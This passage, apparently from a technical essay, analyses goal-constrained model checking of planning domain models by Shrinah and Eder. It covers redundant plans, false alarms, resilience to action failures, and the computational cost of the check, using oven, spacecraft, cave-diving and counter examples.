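The other change in 2020 was to count a violation only if it occurs in a plan that is not *redundant*. A plan is redundant if removing one or more of its actions leaves a plan for the same goal, a definition Shrinah and Eder take from the textbook *Automated Planning* by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso. They call a non-redundant plan that violates the safety property a *valid planning counterexample*. Without this restriction, a model checker could pad a safe plan with unnecessary actions that break the property.

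A sound planner can return a redundant plan, because soundness only requires a plan to work, and a plan with a pointless action can still work. *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (2025) reports that modern *satisficing* planners, which look for any plan instead of the best one, do return such plans. Shrinah and Eder wrote in 2018 that redundant plans are "unreachable by any sound planner", but in 2020 they accepted that sound planners can return them, and limited their method to planners that are guaranteed not to.

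They still claimed that the method returns only valid planning counterexamples, which is not the case. Suppose that the first oven has an extra action, Reset, which leads from the error state S2 back to S0. Someone can now start the oven with the door open, reset it, close the door and start it again:

⟨StartOven, Reset, CloseDoor, StartOven⟩

The plan passes through states S0, S2, S0, S1, S3. It is redundant because ⟨CloseDoor, StartOven⟩ is enough to reach the goal, so Shrinah and Eder's method is supposed to exclude it. But the guard ¬Heat blocks actions only in states where Heat holds, and here Heat holds only in the last state. The run contains an error and reaches the goal, so it satisfies F(Error) ∧ F(Heat), and the model checker reports it.

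The search with one extra bit, v, starts in S0 with v = 0, meaning that no violation has occurred. After StartOven and Reset, it returns to S0, but with v = 1. It treats this as a new state, continues through S1 and reaches S3 with v = 1, which is a counterexample.

The 2018 and 2020 proofs both have a gap here. They conclude that a returned run is a valid planning counterexample because it violates p and reaches the goal, but they never show that the run is non-redundant. In the oven example with the Reset action, the only non-redundant plan is ⟨CloseDoor, StartOven⟩, which is safe, so the method raises a false alarm by Shrinah and Eder's own definition.

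Closing the gap inside the search would take much more computation. The search could ignore any run that visits the same state twice, which would exclude the detour through Reset, but it would then have to store every state on its current path instead of a single bit. Even for a graph small enough to write out in full, it is NP-complete to decide whether a path can lead from one node through a second to a third without visiting any node twice. The ordinary check on the same graph takes time proportional to the graph's size.

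Engineers can instead examine the counterexample after the search, by removing actions and replaying the rest. If no action can be removed without breaking the plan, they have a valid planning counterexample. If a shorter plan still violates p, they can repeat the check on that plan. If every shorter plan is safe, this counterexample depends on redundant actions, but the model may still allow an unsafe plan that has none.

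Suppose the oven with the Reset action can also leave its error state by a longer route. Someone unplugs it, waits, plugs it in and turns the timer, and it heats up with the door still open. Including StartOven, this plan has five actions, each possible only after the one before, so it is not redundant. A search that returns the shortest counterexample will instead find the four-action plan that uses Reset. An engineer who dismisses that plan as a detour and declares the model safe will miss the real fault.

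### Redundant actions and redundant states

The verdict on a plan also depends on whether "redundant" refers to its actions or to the states it passes through. Shrinah and Eder define redundancy by actions. Under a definition by states, a plan is redundant if removing some of its states leaves the state sequence of another plan, which may use different actions.

Both definitions make the detour through Reset redundant, but they disagree about other plans:

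| Plan | Redundant by actions? | Redundant by states? |
|---|---|---|
| Oven: start with the door open, reset, close the door, start again | yes | yes |
| Spacecraft: start the recorder, take a photo, stop the recorder, start the radio, send | yes | no |
| Second oven with a shortcut: start with the door open, heat anyway | no | yes |

The spacecraft plan comes from the model in which StartRadio lacks its precondition. StopRecorder is redundant there because the other four actions still send the photo without it. But no state can be left out, because no single action both stops the recorder and starts the radio.

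For the last row, suppose the second oven also has an action, QuickHeat, that closes the door and heats the oven in one step, going directly from S0 to S3. The unsafe plan S0, S2, S3 still needs both of its actions, so it is not redundant by actions. But QuickHeat allows S2 to be skipped, so the plan is redundant by states.

Under a definition by states, an unsafe plan would therefore not count against the model if the model also allowed a shorter safe one. A planner that doesn't look for the shortest plan could still return the unsafe plan. The definition by actions avoids this mistake, but it excludes plans that a sensible engineer would prefer. Every safe plan for the faulty spacecraft model contains StopRecorder, which makes the plan redundant, so the only non-redundant plans are the two unsafe ones with four actions.

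The cave-diving model has a similar problem. A diver who swims to the first location, takes a photo and swims back uses three tanks of oxygen. Preparing a fourth as a reserve is a redundant action, so a non-redundant plan for this task never includes a spare tank.

### More than the non-redundant plans

A "safe" verdict covers the plan in which the diver has a spare tank. The proof requires only that a plan's last state is its first goal state. The guard does not rule out such a plan, so the model checker examines it even if it contains detours.

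Every non-redundant plan stops at the first goal state it reaches. If a plan continued past that state, the actions up to it would already form a plan, and the remaining actions would be redundant. Many redundant plans also stop at their first goal state, so Shrinah and Eder's restriction to non-redundant planners is stricter than a "safe" verdict requires.

An "unsafe" verdict means that at least one plan that stops at the goal violates p, but that plan may contain a detour that a given planner would never take. Detours can therefore cause false alarms, but they can't make an unsafe model appear safe, because the model checker also checks every plan without detours.

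A "safe" verdict covers a plan only up to its first goal state. In one cave-diving experiment, Shrinah and Eder checked the full goal, a photo and a diver out of the water, but left out the guard. Spin returned a run in which the diver prepares four tanks, takes the photo, surfaces, then goes back in and swims to the first location with the last tank. The part of the run that ends when the diver surfaces is a safe plan, and the fatal second dive comes after it. With the guard in place, Spin found no counterexample.

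This suggests a simple way to extend a "safe" verdict to every sound planner. Before a plan is executed, a program replays it and cuts it off at the first state where the goal holds. The shortened plan stops at the goal, so the verdict covers it. The program needs only one pass over the states and doesn't have to look for redundant actions. This method assumes that the formal goal includes everything the user wants. Otherwise, the program may cut off a useful part of the plan.

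In 2020 Shrinah and Eder wrote that they planned to consider a weaker form of non-redundancy. For "safe" verdicts, the existing proof already holds under a weaker condition than non-redundancy, that plans stop at their first goal state. Shrinah's doctoral thesis, *Verification and Validation of Planning Domain Models*, followed in December 2023, according to the University of Bristol's record of the paper.

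### Which planners stop at the goal

A cost-optimal planner always returns a lowest-cost plan. If every action has a positive cost, it never returns a redundant plan, because removing the redundant actions would give a plan with a lower cost. A planner that always returns a plan with the fewest actions never returns a redundant plan either.

This argument fails when some actions have zero cost. If StopRecorder has zero cost, the safe spacecraft plan with five actions has the same total cost as the unsafe one with four, so a cost-optimal planner may return either. Such a planner also need not stop at the goal, unless its search method guarantees that it does.

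Even a valid planning counterexample may be one that an optimal planner never returns. In the example of the oven that someone can unplug and restart, the five-action plan is unsafe and non-redundant, but a planner that minimises the number of actions always returns ⟨CloseDoor, StartOven⟩. In 2018 Shrinah and Eder described the counterexamples from their method as reachable by any sound planner, but it is more accurate to say that *some* sound planner could return them.

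Many planners search forward from the initial state, extending one sequence of actions at a time, and halt when they find a state where the goal holds. Their plans always end at the first goal state they reach, because the planner tests each state for the goal before extending the sequence past it. A "safe" verdict therefore covers these plans even if the planner is greedy or incomplete.

Forward planners usually also keep a list of the states they have visited and ignore any path that leads back to one of them. Such a planner can't output the detour through Reset, because the detour revisits S0. The model checker's counterexample is therefore a false alarm for this planner.

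The danger becomes real if the error has an effect that Reset doesn't undo. Suppose that starting the oven with the door open switches on a warning lamp, which stays on after a reset. The state after Reset is then different from S0, so the planner doesn't treat it as already visited. If the planner tries StartOven first and continues from the resulting state, it can return the whole four-action plan. This plan is still redundant, so Shrinah and Eder's definition excludes it, but the model checker is right to report it.

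SAT-based planners turn the question "is there a plan with n steps?" into a logical formula and give it to a program that looks for a way to make the formula true. The basic formula requires the goal to hold after step n, but doesn't forbid it from holding earlier. If the planner tries n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, with one action per step, the first plan it finds is a shortest one and has no redundant actions. But a planner may skip some lengths to save time. If it goes straight from n = 0 to n = 5, the plan has room for unnecessary actions and may reach the goal, leave it and come back. A "safe" verdict doesn't cover the part of such a plan after the first goal state. Cutting that part off closes the gap, as does adding to the formula a requirement that the goal be false at every step before n.

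Some SAT-based planners also put several actions into one step if the actions can happen in any order with the same result. A plan with the fewest steps can then contain unnecessary actions, because putting an extra action in an existing step doesn't add a step.

Parallel steps can also hide a violation between two safe states. In the faulty spacecraft model, StopRecorder and StartRadio don't interfere with each other, so a planner can put both into the same step. Only the recorder is on before the step and only the radio is on after it, so both states are safe. But if the spacecraft starts the radio first, both devices are briefly on together, which is unsafe. Replaying the plan one step at a time misses this violation. The model checker finds it because it works with single actions and tries them in either order. If it finds no violation in any order, the result covers whichever order the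 spacecraft uses, provided that the resulting sequence stops at the goal. The verdict doesn't cover devices that switch at exactly the same moment, because a model with one action at a time can't represent that.

Finally, PDDL3 lets modellers state *preferences*, conditions that a plan should satisfy but can violate and still be valid. Suppose the goal is to send a photo, and the modeller would also prefer the spacecraft to store a second one. A planner that tries to satisfy the preference may continue after sending the first photo. A check that uses only the mandatory goal covers the plan up to the first transmission, so it does not cover any later steps taken to store the second photo.

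### Removing redundant actions

Satisficing planners return redundant plans, so researchers have developed programs that shorten the plans afterwards. *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* calls a plan *perfectly justified* if no subsequence of its actions is redundant, a term it traces to Fink and Yang (1992). This is the same requirement as Shrinah and Eder's non-redundancy, so a planner combined with a program that always produces perfectly justified plans would count as non-redundant.

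Testing a single reduction is easy, because a program only has to leave out the actions and replay the rest. But a plan with n actions has 2ⁿ subsequences, and testing the removal of one action at a time can miss redundancies, because two actions may be redundant together even though neither can be removed alone. For example, a plan may open a valve and later close it again when the goal requires the valve to be closed. Removing only the second action leaves the valve open, and removing only the first may also fail if closing a valve requires it to be open. In general, deciding whether any redundant subsequence exists is NP-complete.

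Nakhost and Müller's *Action Elimination*, from 2010, is a faster method that does not find every redundant subsequence. Starting at the beginning of the plan, it tentatively removes one action and replays the rest, also removing every later action that has become impossible. If the goal still holds at the end, the removals are permanent. Otherwise the method restores the removed actions and tries the next action. In the valve example, it removes the opening action, then the closing action, which has become impossible, and still reaches the goal with the valve closed. The number of action tests grows at most with the square of the plan's length.

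Action Elimination turns the safe plan from the faulty spacecraft model into an unsafe one. It first removes StartRecorder, which makes TakePhoto, StopRecorder and Send impossible. The goal then fails, so the method restores all four actions. Removing TakePhoto makes Send impossible, so TakePhoto stays. But without StopRecorder, the remaining actions still work and the photo is still sent, so the method makes this removal permanent. The spacecraft then turns on its radio while the recorder is running.

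The method works as intended here, because StopRecorder is unnecessary for the goal. The action matters only for a safety requirement that is missing from the model. Once StartRadio requires the recorder to be off, removing StopRecorder also makes StartRadio and Send impossible, so Action Elimination keeps it.

An engineer who checks individual plans should therefore check them after any program has shortened them. If the model has passed the goal-constrained check, the order doesn't matter as long as the shortened plan stops at its first goal state, because the verdict already covers that plan.

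### One initial state, one goal and one finite model

A "safe" verdict covers plans from the initial state s₀ to the goal used in the check, and it also covers plans to that goal from some other states. Suppose the model's actions can lead from s₀ to a state s without passing through a goal state. Joining that path to any plan that starts from s and stops at the goal gives a plan from s₀ that also stops at the goal. The verdict covers the joined plan, so the part from s onwards is safe too. A planner can therefore replan for the same goal halfway through a mission without a new check, if everything so far has gone as the model describes.

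A different goal needs its own check, even if it is only slightly stronger or weaker. Strengthening a goal can turn an "unsafe" verdict into a "safe" one, as it did when the cave diver also had to leave the water. It can also turn a "safe" verdict into an "unsafe" one. In the faulty spacecraft model, the goal "recorder on" is safe because the only plan that stops at this goal is ⟨StartRecorder⟩. Every plan for "recorder on and photo sent" is unsafe because the radio must be on to send the photo and the recorder can't start again once the radio is on, so both have to be on at the same time.

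The model checker also needs a grounded model with a finite number of states. A result for a cave with four locations and one diver doesn't carry over to a larger cave or a second diver, even if the PDDL action definitions are identical, because new objects add grounded actions and states. For numbers such as battery charge, the modeller must choose a finite range and a step size, and the verdict holds only for a planner that uses the same range and step size.

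A "safe" verdict holds for the original domain model if the translation for the model checker keeps all the original runs, with the same states and the same goal, even if it also allows extra runs. An "unsafe" verdict may then come from one of the extra runs. If the translation loses runs, for instance because someone forgot an action, a "safe" verdict doesn't cover the plans whose runs are missing, though an "unsafe" verdict can still be correct.

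The same rule applies to deliberate simplifications. In their cave-diving experiments, Shrinah and Eder ignored a condition called "precludes", considered only one diver and changed some actions so the diver could go back into the water after a dive. Ignoring a condition and allowing more dives should only add runs, so neither change weakens the "safe" verdict. Limiting the model to one diver removes runs, so a team of divers would need another check.

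The search also has to finish, as it did in the cave-diving experiments. A breadth-first search, which checks all sequences of one action, then all sequences of two, and so on, may still give a useful partial result if it runs out of memory or time. For example, if it completes 20 levels without finding a counterexample, every plan of up to 20 actions that stops at the goal is safe, which is enough for a planner that never returns longer plans.

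Spin normally searches depth-first, following one sequence of actions as far as it can before trying another. If the search stops early, it may have examined sequences thousands of actions long but missed an unsafe plan with only two.

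## Whether a violation that never leads to the goal is a false alarm

The goal-constrained check does not report a violation that never leads to the goal, such as the error in the first oven. Shrinah and Eder regard such violations as false alarms. One of these, in their main worked example, is a diver running out of oxygen.

### Four checks on a cave dive

The International Planning Competition's *Competition Domains* describes the original version of the example. The planner hires divers, each carrying up to four tanks, to photograph certain places in a cave or leave full tanks there for other divers. The cave is too narrow for two divers at once, and each diver can make only one trip because it ends with decompression.

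Shrinah and Eder allow only one diver, who may go back in after surfacing. Every swim and every photo uses one tank, and the diver can surface only at the entrance, L0. The diver drowns at any other underwater location if there is no full tank there or in hand. To meet the full goal, the diver must have photographed L1, the location next to the entrance, and be out of the water.

| What the tool looked for | What it returned |
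|---|---|
| a drowning | prepare one tank, enter the water, swim to L1 |
| a drowning and a photo of L1 | prepare two tanks, enter the water, swim to L1, take the photo |
| a drowning and the full goal, without the guard | prepare four tanks, enter the water, swim to L1, take the photo, swim to L0, decompress, enter the water, swim to L1 |
| a drowning and the full goal, with the guard | no counterexample |

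Spin and the planner MIPS-XXL gave the same results in the first two checks and the last, where both searched exhaustively. The third check used only Spin, on a model without the guard that stops every run at the goal.

In the first counterexample, the diver uses the only tank on the way to L1. In the second, the swim uses one tank and taking the photo uses the other, so the diver drowns in the same step that produces the photo. In the third, the diver achieves the full goal and then makes a fatal swim, which is possible only because of the change to the competition's rules.

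Shrinah and Eder regard all three counterexamples as obviously unreachable. The third is clearly unreachable for a planner that stops at the goal. The second is unreachable only if nobody gives the planner the photo as its whole goal. They call such a goal illegal because it leaves out the diver's return, but a planner given that goal and looking for the shortest plan would produce exactly this sequence. The first counterexample achieves neither part of the goal, so it is the real test of whether a violation that never leads to the goal should count.

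### Why the last check finds nothing

In this model, no run can reach the full goal after a drowning, because a diver without oxygen can't swim back to the entrance to surface and there is no second diver to bring a tank.

Shrinah and Eder correctly present the result as evidence that the model is safe for this property and goal, but they don't discuss how little it depends on the model's actions. Suppose the safety condition p holds in every goal state and, once it has failed, never holds again. A run that violates p then can't reach the goal afterwards, and the guard prevents a run from violating p after reaching the goal. The goal-constrained check therefore passes whatever else the model allows.

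For example, an engineer might give a robot the goal "at the target and undamaged" in a model where damage can't be repaired. The check will pass even if half of the robot's possible moves lead off a cliff. The preliminary reachability check won't reveal the problem either, as long as one route to the target exists.

The check can still find faults that make damage reversible in the model. If the modeller had forgotten that swimming requires a full tank, a diver who ran out of oxygen at L1 could swim back to L0 and surface. The check would then return a plan that completes the whole task with only two tanks. But it can't report any hazard from which the goal is unreachable.

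### What holds if a plan stops partway

The main argument for ignoring violations that never lead to the goal is that a sound planner never returns a sequence that misses the goal. *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events* (Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát, 2020) similarly notes that executing a plan in a static environment implicitly avoids dead ends, because plans contain no actions that lead to them.

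A "safe" verdict is also useful if execution stops early, although Shrinah and Eder don't make this argument. The condition p holds in every state of a covered plan, so it holds wherever the plan stops. If nothing has changed in the meantime, the system can resume from there and reach the goal with the remaining actions.

If an action fails without changing anything, a system that notices the failure can also replan for the same goal without using that action. The system is still in a state that the original plan passes through, so the verdict covers the new plan too.

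### When nobody notices a failure

One plan that passes the cave-diving check is to prepare three tanks, enter the water, swim to L1, take the photo, swim back and surface. Suppose one tank stays empty because its preparation failed. Two tanks are enough for the swim to L1 and the photo, so an executive that checks only whether the next action is possible will let the diver continue and run out of oxygen at L1.

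The actions that took effect were preparing two tanks, entering the water, swimming to L1 and taking the photo, which is the second counterexample in the table. If two of the three preparations fail, the result is the first counterexample.

Shrinah and Eder are right that no sound planner would choose these sequences for the full goal, but one or two failures can turn an approved plan into either of them. They don't consider this possibility when they call the sequences unreachable. A monitor that compares the number of full tanks with the number the plan expects would prevent both accidents. Whether the violations are false alarms therefore depends on the monitor, which the check doesn't examine.

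A mistake in the model can lead to the same accident without any action failing. Suppose a current makes the outward swim use two tanks instead of the one in the model. The diver sets out with three, arrives at L1 with one and uses it for the photo. Neither the goal-constrained check nor a check of G(p) can detect the wrong number, because both rely on the model that contains it.

### When replanning can't save the original goal

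In *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues list several reasons why actions fail, including outside events, faulty equipment, missing resources and incorrectly modeled preconditions. The usual response is to make a new plan from the current state, but there may be no plan that reaches the goal from there. For example, a robot on a network of one-way paths may find its next path blocked and have no other route to its destination.

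They therefore look for plans that leave alternatives. A state is *0-resilient* if a plan leads from it to the goal. For k > 0, a state is *k-resilient* if the goal already holds there, or if some action leads to another k-resilient state and the current state would still be (k − 1)-resilient if that action failed and could no longer be used. A k-resilient plan passes only through k-resilient states, so the goal stays reachable after up to k failures.

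In the example map, location F has only one connection to the destination, a railway, so a traveller there can't reach the destination if that railway fails. Location D has a direct road, a direct railway and a detour through F, so a traveller there can still reach the destination after two failures.

Aineto and colleagues tested their algorithm, RESPLAN, on 106 problems from planning competitions, with half an hour and 32 gigabytes of memory for each. It found plans that could survive one failure for 56 problems, proved that 7 had no such plan, and left the other 43 undecided. It found plans that could survive two failures for 12 problems, and none that could survive three.

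These figures don't give the share of plans that a single failure would ruin, because the undecided problems may have resilient plans too. Resilience probably also looks more common than it is, because Aineto and colleagues chose domains with spare vehicles and alternative routes. RESPLAN found plans that survive three failures for 21 of 30 problems that they designed to allow high resilience. *Improving Resilient Planning Through Landmarks and Regressed State Formulas* (Rovetta, Gerevini and colleagues, 2025) reports a faster version, with large gains when no resilient plan exists.

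If the original goal can no longer be reached, the system needs a new one. When the diver's camera floods at L1, the new goal may be to get out of the water. Drilling equipment may likewise need a plan just to reach a safe state. The original verification result doesn't cover these plans because they have a different goal.

Engineers can check such recovery plans in advance. For example, they can add an action called Interrupt that is possible in every state and makes a new fact, *interrupted*, true, then set the goal to "*interrupted* and out of the water". Shrinah and Eder don't propose this method. A single search from the normal initial state then includes an interruption at every state that a run can reach before meeting this goal. If the search finds no counterexample, every recovery plan that starts from one of these states and stops at the goal is safe. But the check can pass even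 if some of these states have no recovery plan, such as one where a diver is stranded deep in the cave with too few tanks to get home.

### Ships and shrinking platforms

Events outside the system's control can cause damage even if every planned action works. Chrpa and colleagues measured this in two simulated domains. In one, a version of the underwater vehicle domain, the vehicle must take samples among passing ships. In the other, an agent collects objects by crossing platforms that can shrink and disappear while it stands on them.

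They compared four strategies. The first two ignore possible events when planning. One of them replans when its next action is impossible, and the other replans after every event. When danger is close, the third heads for the nearest *safe state*, which is a state that events alone can't turn into a dead end. The fourth limits the number of consecutive unsafe actions in its plan and crosses unsafe stretches only with action sequences that work whatever events occur. If it can't find such a sequence, it waits.

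Each strategy had 100 attempts at six problems in each domain. These are the total numbers of successes out of 600:

| Strategy | Underwater vehicle | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Replan when the next action is impossible | 441 | 79 |
| Replan after every event | 413 | 47 |
| Head for safety when danger is close | 573 | 563 |
| Move between safe states | 600 | 600 |

Replanning more often did not help overall, because a new plan that ignores future events can be just as dangerous as the old one. The perfect scores also depended on experts specifying the safe states beforehand and on those states lying close together. If the agent had to cross three shrinking platforms in a row, it would wait forever under the fourth strategy, although a more flexible strategy could get it across.

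*On Eventual Applicability of Plans in Dynamic Environments with Cyclic Phenomena* (Chrpa, Pilát and Med, 2021) removed the need for experts to specify the safe states. Its method identifies the events that can cause a dead end and tests whether other events could ever make the first ones possible from a given state. If not, the state is safe. The method then looks for plans whose dangerous stretches will eventually become passable, for instance when a ship has moved far enough away.

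A goal-constrained check wouldn't reveal the danger to the underwater vehicle, even if an engineer added the ships' movements to the model. A destroyed vehicle can't collect samples or return, so a collision is a dead end and the check that the vehicle is never destroyed would pass. Yet the vehicle failed in 159 of 600 attempts with the first replanning strategy. Checking G(p) on the same model wouldn't help much either, because the model contains every move the vehicle could make, and the check would report a possible collision however carefully the vehicle moved. To tell careful plans from careless ones, engineers need a test of robustness to events, such as the one by Chrpa and Karpas described earlier.

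### Hazards that the system could have avoided

Researchers increasingly train a *policy*, which assigns an action to each state, instead of having a planner produce a sequence of actions. The argument that a sound planner never produces a plan leading to a dead end doesn't apply to learned policies, because they aren't guaranteed to lead to the goal.

In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain (2026) study the safety of policies whose actions can have several possible outcomes, without requiring the policies to reach a goal. They call a state *unsafe* if no policy can guarantee avoiding failure from there, and *safe* otherwise. A *fault* is an action chosen in a safe state that can lead to an unsafe one.

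One of Schmalz and Jain's algorithms finds all unsafe states by working backwards from the failure states. It marks every action that could lead to a failure state. If all the actions in a state are marked, that state is unsafe too, and the algorithm continues from there. In the worst case, this takes time proportional to the size of the state graph, but in practice there are usually too many unsafe states to find them all. So they also developed an algorithm that starts from an existing policy and changes it only where it is unsafe.

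Their definition, unlike G(p), doesn't make a state unsafe just because the diver could drown. Unlike the goal-constrained check, it counts a drowning even if the diver never reaches the goal. If waiting is allowed in the cave domain, the definition identifies the mistake in each of the first two counterexamples. At L0 with one tank, the diver could stay at the entrance, so swimming to L1 is a fault. At L1 with one tank, the diver could swim home, so taking the photo is a fault.

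### Removing a hazard without losing safe plans

Two changes to the preconditions in the cave model would address these faults. After a swim to any location except L0, the diver must still have a full tank in hand or find one there. After a photo, a full tank must remain in hand or at the location. With these preconditions, no legal sequence of actions leads to a drowning, so G(p) holds.

These changes forbid only steps that lead directly to a drowning, so any plan they remove was unsafe. Once the goal-constrained check has passed, they also keep every plan that stops at that goal, because no such plan contains a forbidden step. This holds for any model and any condition p on single states. Shrinah and Eder's warning about unnecessary restrictions applies to broader repairs, such as requiring two tanks for every swim, not to these changes. Designers may be tempted to make broader repairs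 in a large model, where the exact precondition may be long and hard to write.

The new preconditions also help when preparation fails. If the diver has one full tank, an executive that checks preconditions blocks the swim from L0 to L1. With two, it allows the swim but blocks the photo, and the diver can return on the last tank. In the example with the current, the diver arrives at L1 with one tank instead of two, so the executive again blocks the photo. If the return swim in the same current uses only one tank, the diver gets home.

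The stricter model still has a gap, because the safety property doesn't require the diver to be able to return to the entrance. A diver who is two swims from the entrance with one tank, and no others along the way, satisfies the property but can't get out. To prevent this, the property would have to require enough tanks for the whole return.

### Choosing between the checks

An engineer can run both checks on the guarded model, with three possible results:

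| G(p) | Goal-constrained check | What the results mean |
|---|---|---|
| holds | passes | no legal sequence violates p before or on first reaching the goal |
| fails | passes | violations are possible, but the goal is unreachable after them |
| fails | fails | at least one plan that stops at the goal violates p |

The first oven and the original cave model belong in the middle row. Whether that is good enough depends on how the system executes its plans. The goal-constrained result is enough if a sound planner makes every plan for the goal in question, nothing else changes the world, and a monitor detects every failure before the next action. It also suits a designer who only needs to know whether a faulty model can produce an unsafe plan, because a failure of G(p) alone doesn't show whether it can.

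If the executive may continue after an unnoticed failure, the engineer should add preconditions until G(p) holds. Execution then stays safe even if some actions have no effect, as long as the executive checks every precondition against the real state. For a system that sets its own goals, the engineer should check G(p) without the guard, so that the result doesn't depend on a particular goal. Learned policies need at least a test for the kind of fault Schmalz and Jain define. Systems that operate among ships or other moving hazards need a model that includes the hazards' movements.

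Drilling systems have few sensors, according to the University of Bristol, so a monitor may miss a failed action. A hazard in the middle row is therefore worth removing from a drilling model even though no plan contains it.

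## What the check costs for one goal and for many

The goal-constrained check can skip everything beyond the goal. But after finding a violation, it must keep searching to determine whether the violation leads to the goal. It can therefore take less or more computation than checking G(p), depending on the model.

Both checks are PSPACE-complete, like classical planning itself, and every known algorithm for such problems can take exponential time in the worst case. With the extra bit v that records a violation, finding an unsafe plan is an ordinary planning problem whose goal is "g holds and v is 1". It is also at least as hard as planning, because if p already fails in the initial state, every plan is unsafe and finding an unsafe plan means finding any plan. Looking for a violation of G(p) is a planning problem too, with ¬p as its goal.

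### Counting states

Shrinah and Eder compared the two checks in two experiments with Spin and MIPS-XXL. They counted the states that each tool evaluated before it found a counterexample or ruled one out, because this number, unlike running time, doesn't depend on the computer. They kept the models small enough to explore within 10 gigabytes of memory.

The first model has four variables, each ranging from 0 to 31. Each has one action that adds 1 and another that subtracts 1. The goal is for one variable, the critical variable, to reach 14. The error occurs at a particular value of the critical variable, and Shrinah and Eder varied that value from 1 to 31. They don't give the variables' starting values. If all four start at 0, the model has 32⁴ = 1,048,576 states. A run that stops at the goal can reach only 15 × 32³ = 491,520 of them, because the critical variable takes only the values from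 0 to 14.

When the error came before the goal, the goal-constrained check evaluated more states than the unconstrained one. In a calculated example using breadth-first search, the unconstrained check searches up to 126 states to find an error 5 steps from the start. The goal-constrained check searches up to 3,060 states, because the shortest unsafe plan has 14 steps.

The goal-constrained check needed less computation as the error moved closer to the goal. Shrinah and Eder attribute this to the automaton that tracks the property, because the earlier an error triggers its first transition, the more states the tool has to explore before it reaches the goal. The bit v has the same effect. After an error at 5, the critical variable can drop back to 4 or lower, and the search treats the resulting states as new because v is now 1. Within 14 steps of the start, there are 460 of these extra states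 with an error at 5 and 5 with an error at 12.

When the error lay beyond the goal, the goal-constrained check had to search all 491,520 states up to the goal to confirm that no plan was unsafe, wherever the error was. The unconstrained check could stop at the error, and a breadth-first search would find even an error at 31 within 52,360 states. The unconstrained check searches fewer states here because it doesn't distinguish errors before the goal from errors beyond it. It therefore reports a failure for an error at 5 and for an error at 31, although only the first makes a plan unsafe.

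The second model contains no error, so both checks have to search everything they can reach. It has five variables from 0 to 15, which again gives 16⁵ = 1,048,576 states. Shrinah and Eder moved the goal from 1 to 14. For a goal at k, and again with a start at 0, the guarded model has (k + 1) × 16⁴ reachable states:

| Goal at | States up to the goal | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131,072 | 12.5% |
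| 3 | 262,144 | 25% |
| 7 | 524,288 | 50% |
| 14 | 983,040 | 93.75% |

Spin's results were consistent with this count. The goal-constrained check evaluated fewer states than the unconstrained check, which evaluated the same number each time. The difference shrank as the goal moved deeper.

With MIPS-XXL, the goal-constrained check evaluated fewer states than the unconstrained one only for shallow goals, and more once the goal was deeper than 3. Shrinah and Eder explain that the planner has to build the automaton for the constraint into the model, and that beyond a certain depth the extra states outweigh the saving. That depth gives a rough idea of the overhead. With a goal at depth 4, the goal-constrained search covers 5/16 of the model, so the automaton must have multiplied the number of states by more than 3.2 to outweigh the saving.

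This overhead comes from how the planner handles the constraint. In a model without errors, v is always 0, so the one-bit search would add no states. The saving for shallow goals is further evidence that the planning files contain the guard ¬g, because without it the planner would have had to search the whole model even for a goal at 1.

### What counters leave out

The critical variable can't get past 14 without taking the value 14, so the guard stops the search from going beyond the goal. But planning goals usually combine several facts, and a search can often bypass the few states that satisfy them all. If the goal in the second model were for all five variables to equal 7, only one state would satisfy it. Every other state can be reached without passing through that one, so the guard would not make the search any smaller.

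The counters also have no dead ends. Every variable can go back down, so the goal is still reachable after any error. The experiments therefore don't include a case like the first oven, where the unconstrained check can stop after one step with a false alarm, but the goal-constrained check has to search the whole guarded model to show that the plans are safe. Such false alarms motivated the method, and in a large model this case could require the most computation.

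The models' small size is another limitation. A fifth variable ranging from 0 to 31 would have raised the first model to 33.5 million states. Havelund and colleagues' largest search of the Earth Observer 1 model covered 2.5 billion states, about 2,400 times as many as either counter model has, and still didn't finish. Shrinah and Eder present their experiments as a test of feasibility, and the experiments show that the method works as intended with two different tools. But they give little indication of how much computation it would need for a spacecraft or a drilling rig.

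### One run per goal

Each goal needs its own goal-constrained check. If a goal is a set of facts that must be true, a model with n grounded facts has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty goals. Many of these are impossible or pointless, but someone has to decide which ones are worth checking.

Shrinah and Eder reply that goals typically use only a small number of predicates. They expect their method could check every goal when the set of goals is relatively small. But a few predicates can still produce many goals. The cave-diving goals need only two predicates, one for having photographed a location and one for being out of the water. With ten locations, a goal could require any of 1,023 different sets of photos.

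For larger sets of goals, they suggest reusing earlier verification results, abstraction and symmetry reduction, all as future work. Their own counter models show what each could save:

- **Reuse** means keeping what one run has established for the next. In the second model, 14 separate checks for goals from 1 to 14 visit 7,798,784 states in total. But each check covers all the states of the previous one plus 65,536 more, so a tool that remembered them would visit only 983,040.
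- **Abstraction** leaves out details that don't affect the answer. Three of the four variables in the first model have no influence on the goal or the error, and without them the model has 32 states.
- **Symmetry reduction** treats interchangeable situations as one. The same three variables behave identically, so the tool can ignore which of them has which value. This reduces the first model to 191,488 states.

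If all ten cave locations were interchangeable, only the number of photos would matter, and ten goals would replace the 1,023. Real models are less regular. If some locations are deeper than others, for example, they aren't interchangeable.

A simpler way to save work is to run the unconstrained check first, because if it passes, plans for every goal from that initial state are safe. In the second counter model, this check requires 1,048,576 states, slightly fewer than two goal-constrained checks with goals at 7 and 8 require together. If G(p) fails, the engineer has usually wasted little work, because the search stops at the first violation.

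After a failure, one more search can sometimes check many goals at once. In the cave model, a diver who has run out of oxygen away from the entrance can never surface. A model checker can confirm this by verifying, on the unguarded model, that the diver is never out of the water while v is 1. Any unsafe plan for a goal that includes "out of the water" would have to end in a state where the diver is out of the water and v is 1. If no such state is reachable, all 1,023 goals are safe and don't need separate searches.

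This shortcut has to leave out the guard, because the diver starts out of the water and a guard on that fact would stop every run before it began. The engineer also can't use the formula p′, because without the guard it would count a drowning on a second dive. If the shortcut fails, some of the goals may still be safe, since the violation may come after the goal is reached, so the engineer has to check each goal separately. The shortcut is useless for the counter models, because any value can be reached again after an error.

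### From one problem to a whole domain

All these checks still cover only one initial state and a fixed set of objects, but a PDDL domain file can be used with many others. *The Universal PDDL Domain* (2024) defines a single domain that can take any propositional planning problem as an instance. One way to build such a domain is to represent actions as objects and list their preconditions and effects in the initial state. It would then make no sense to ask whether the domain file alone is safe, because everything that could be unsafe is in the problem file.

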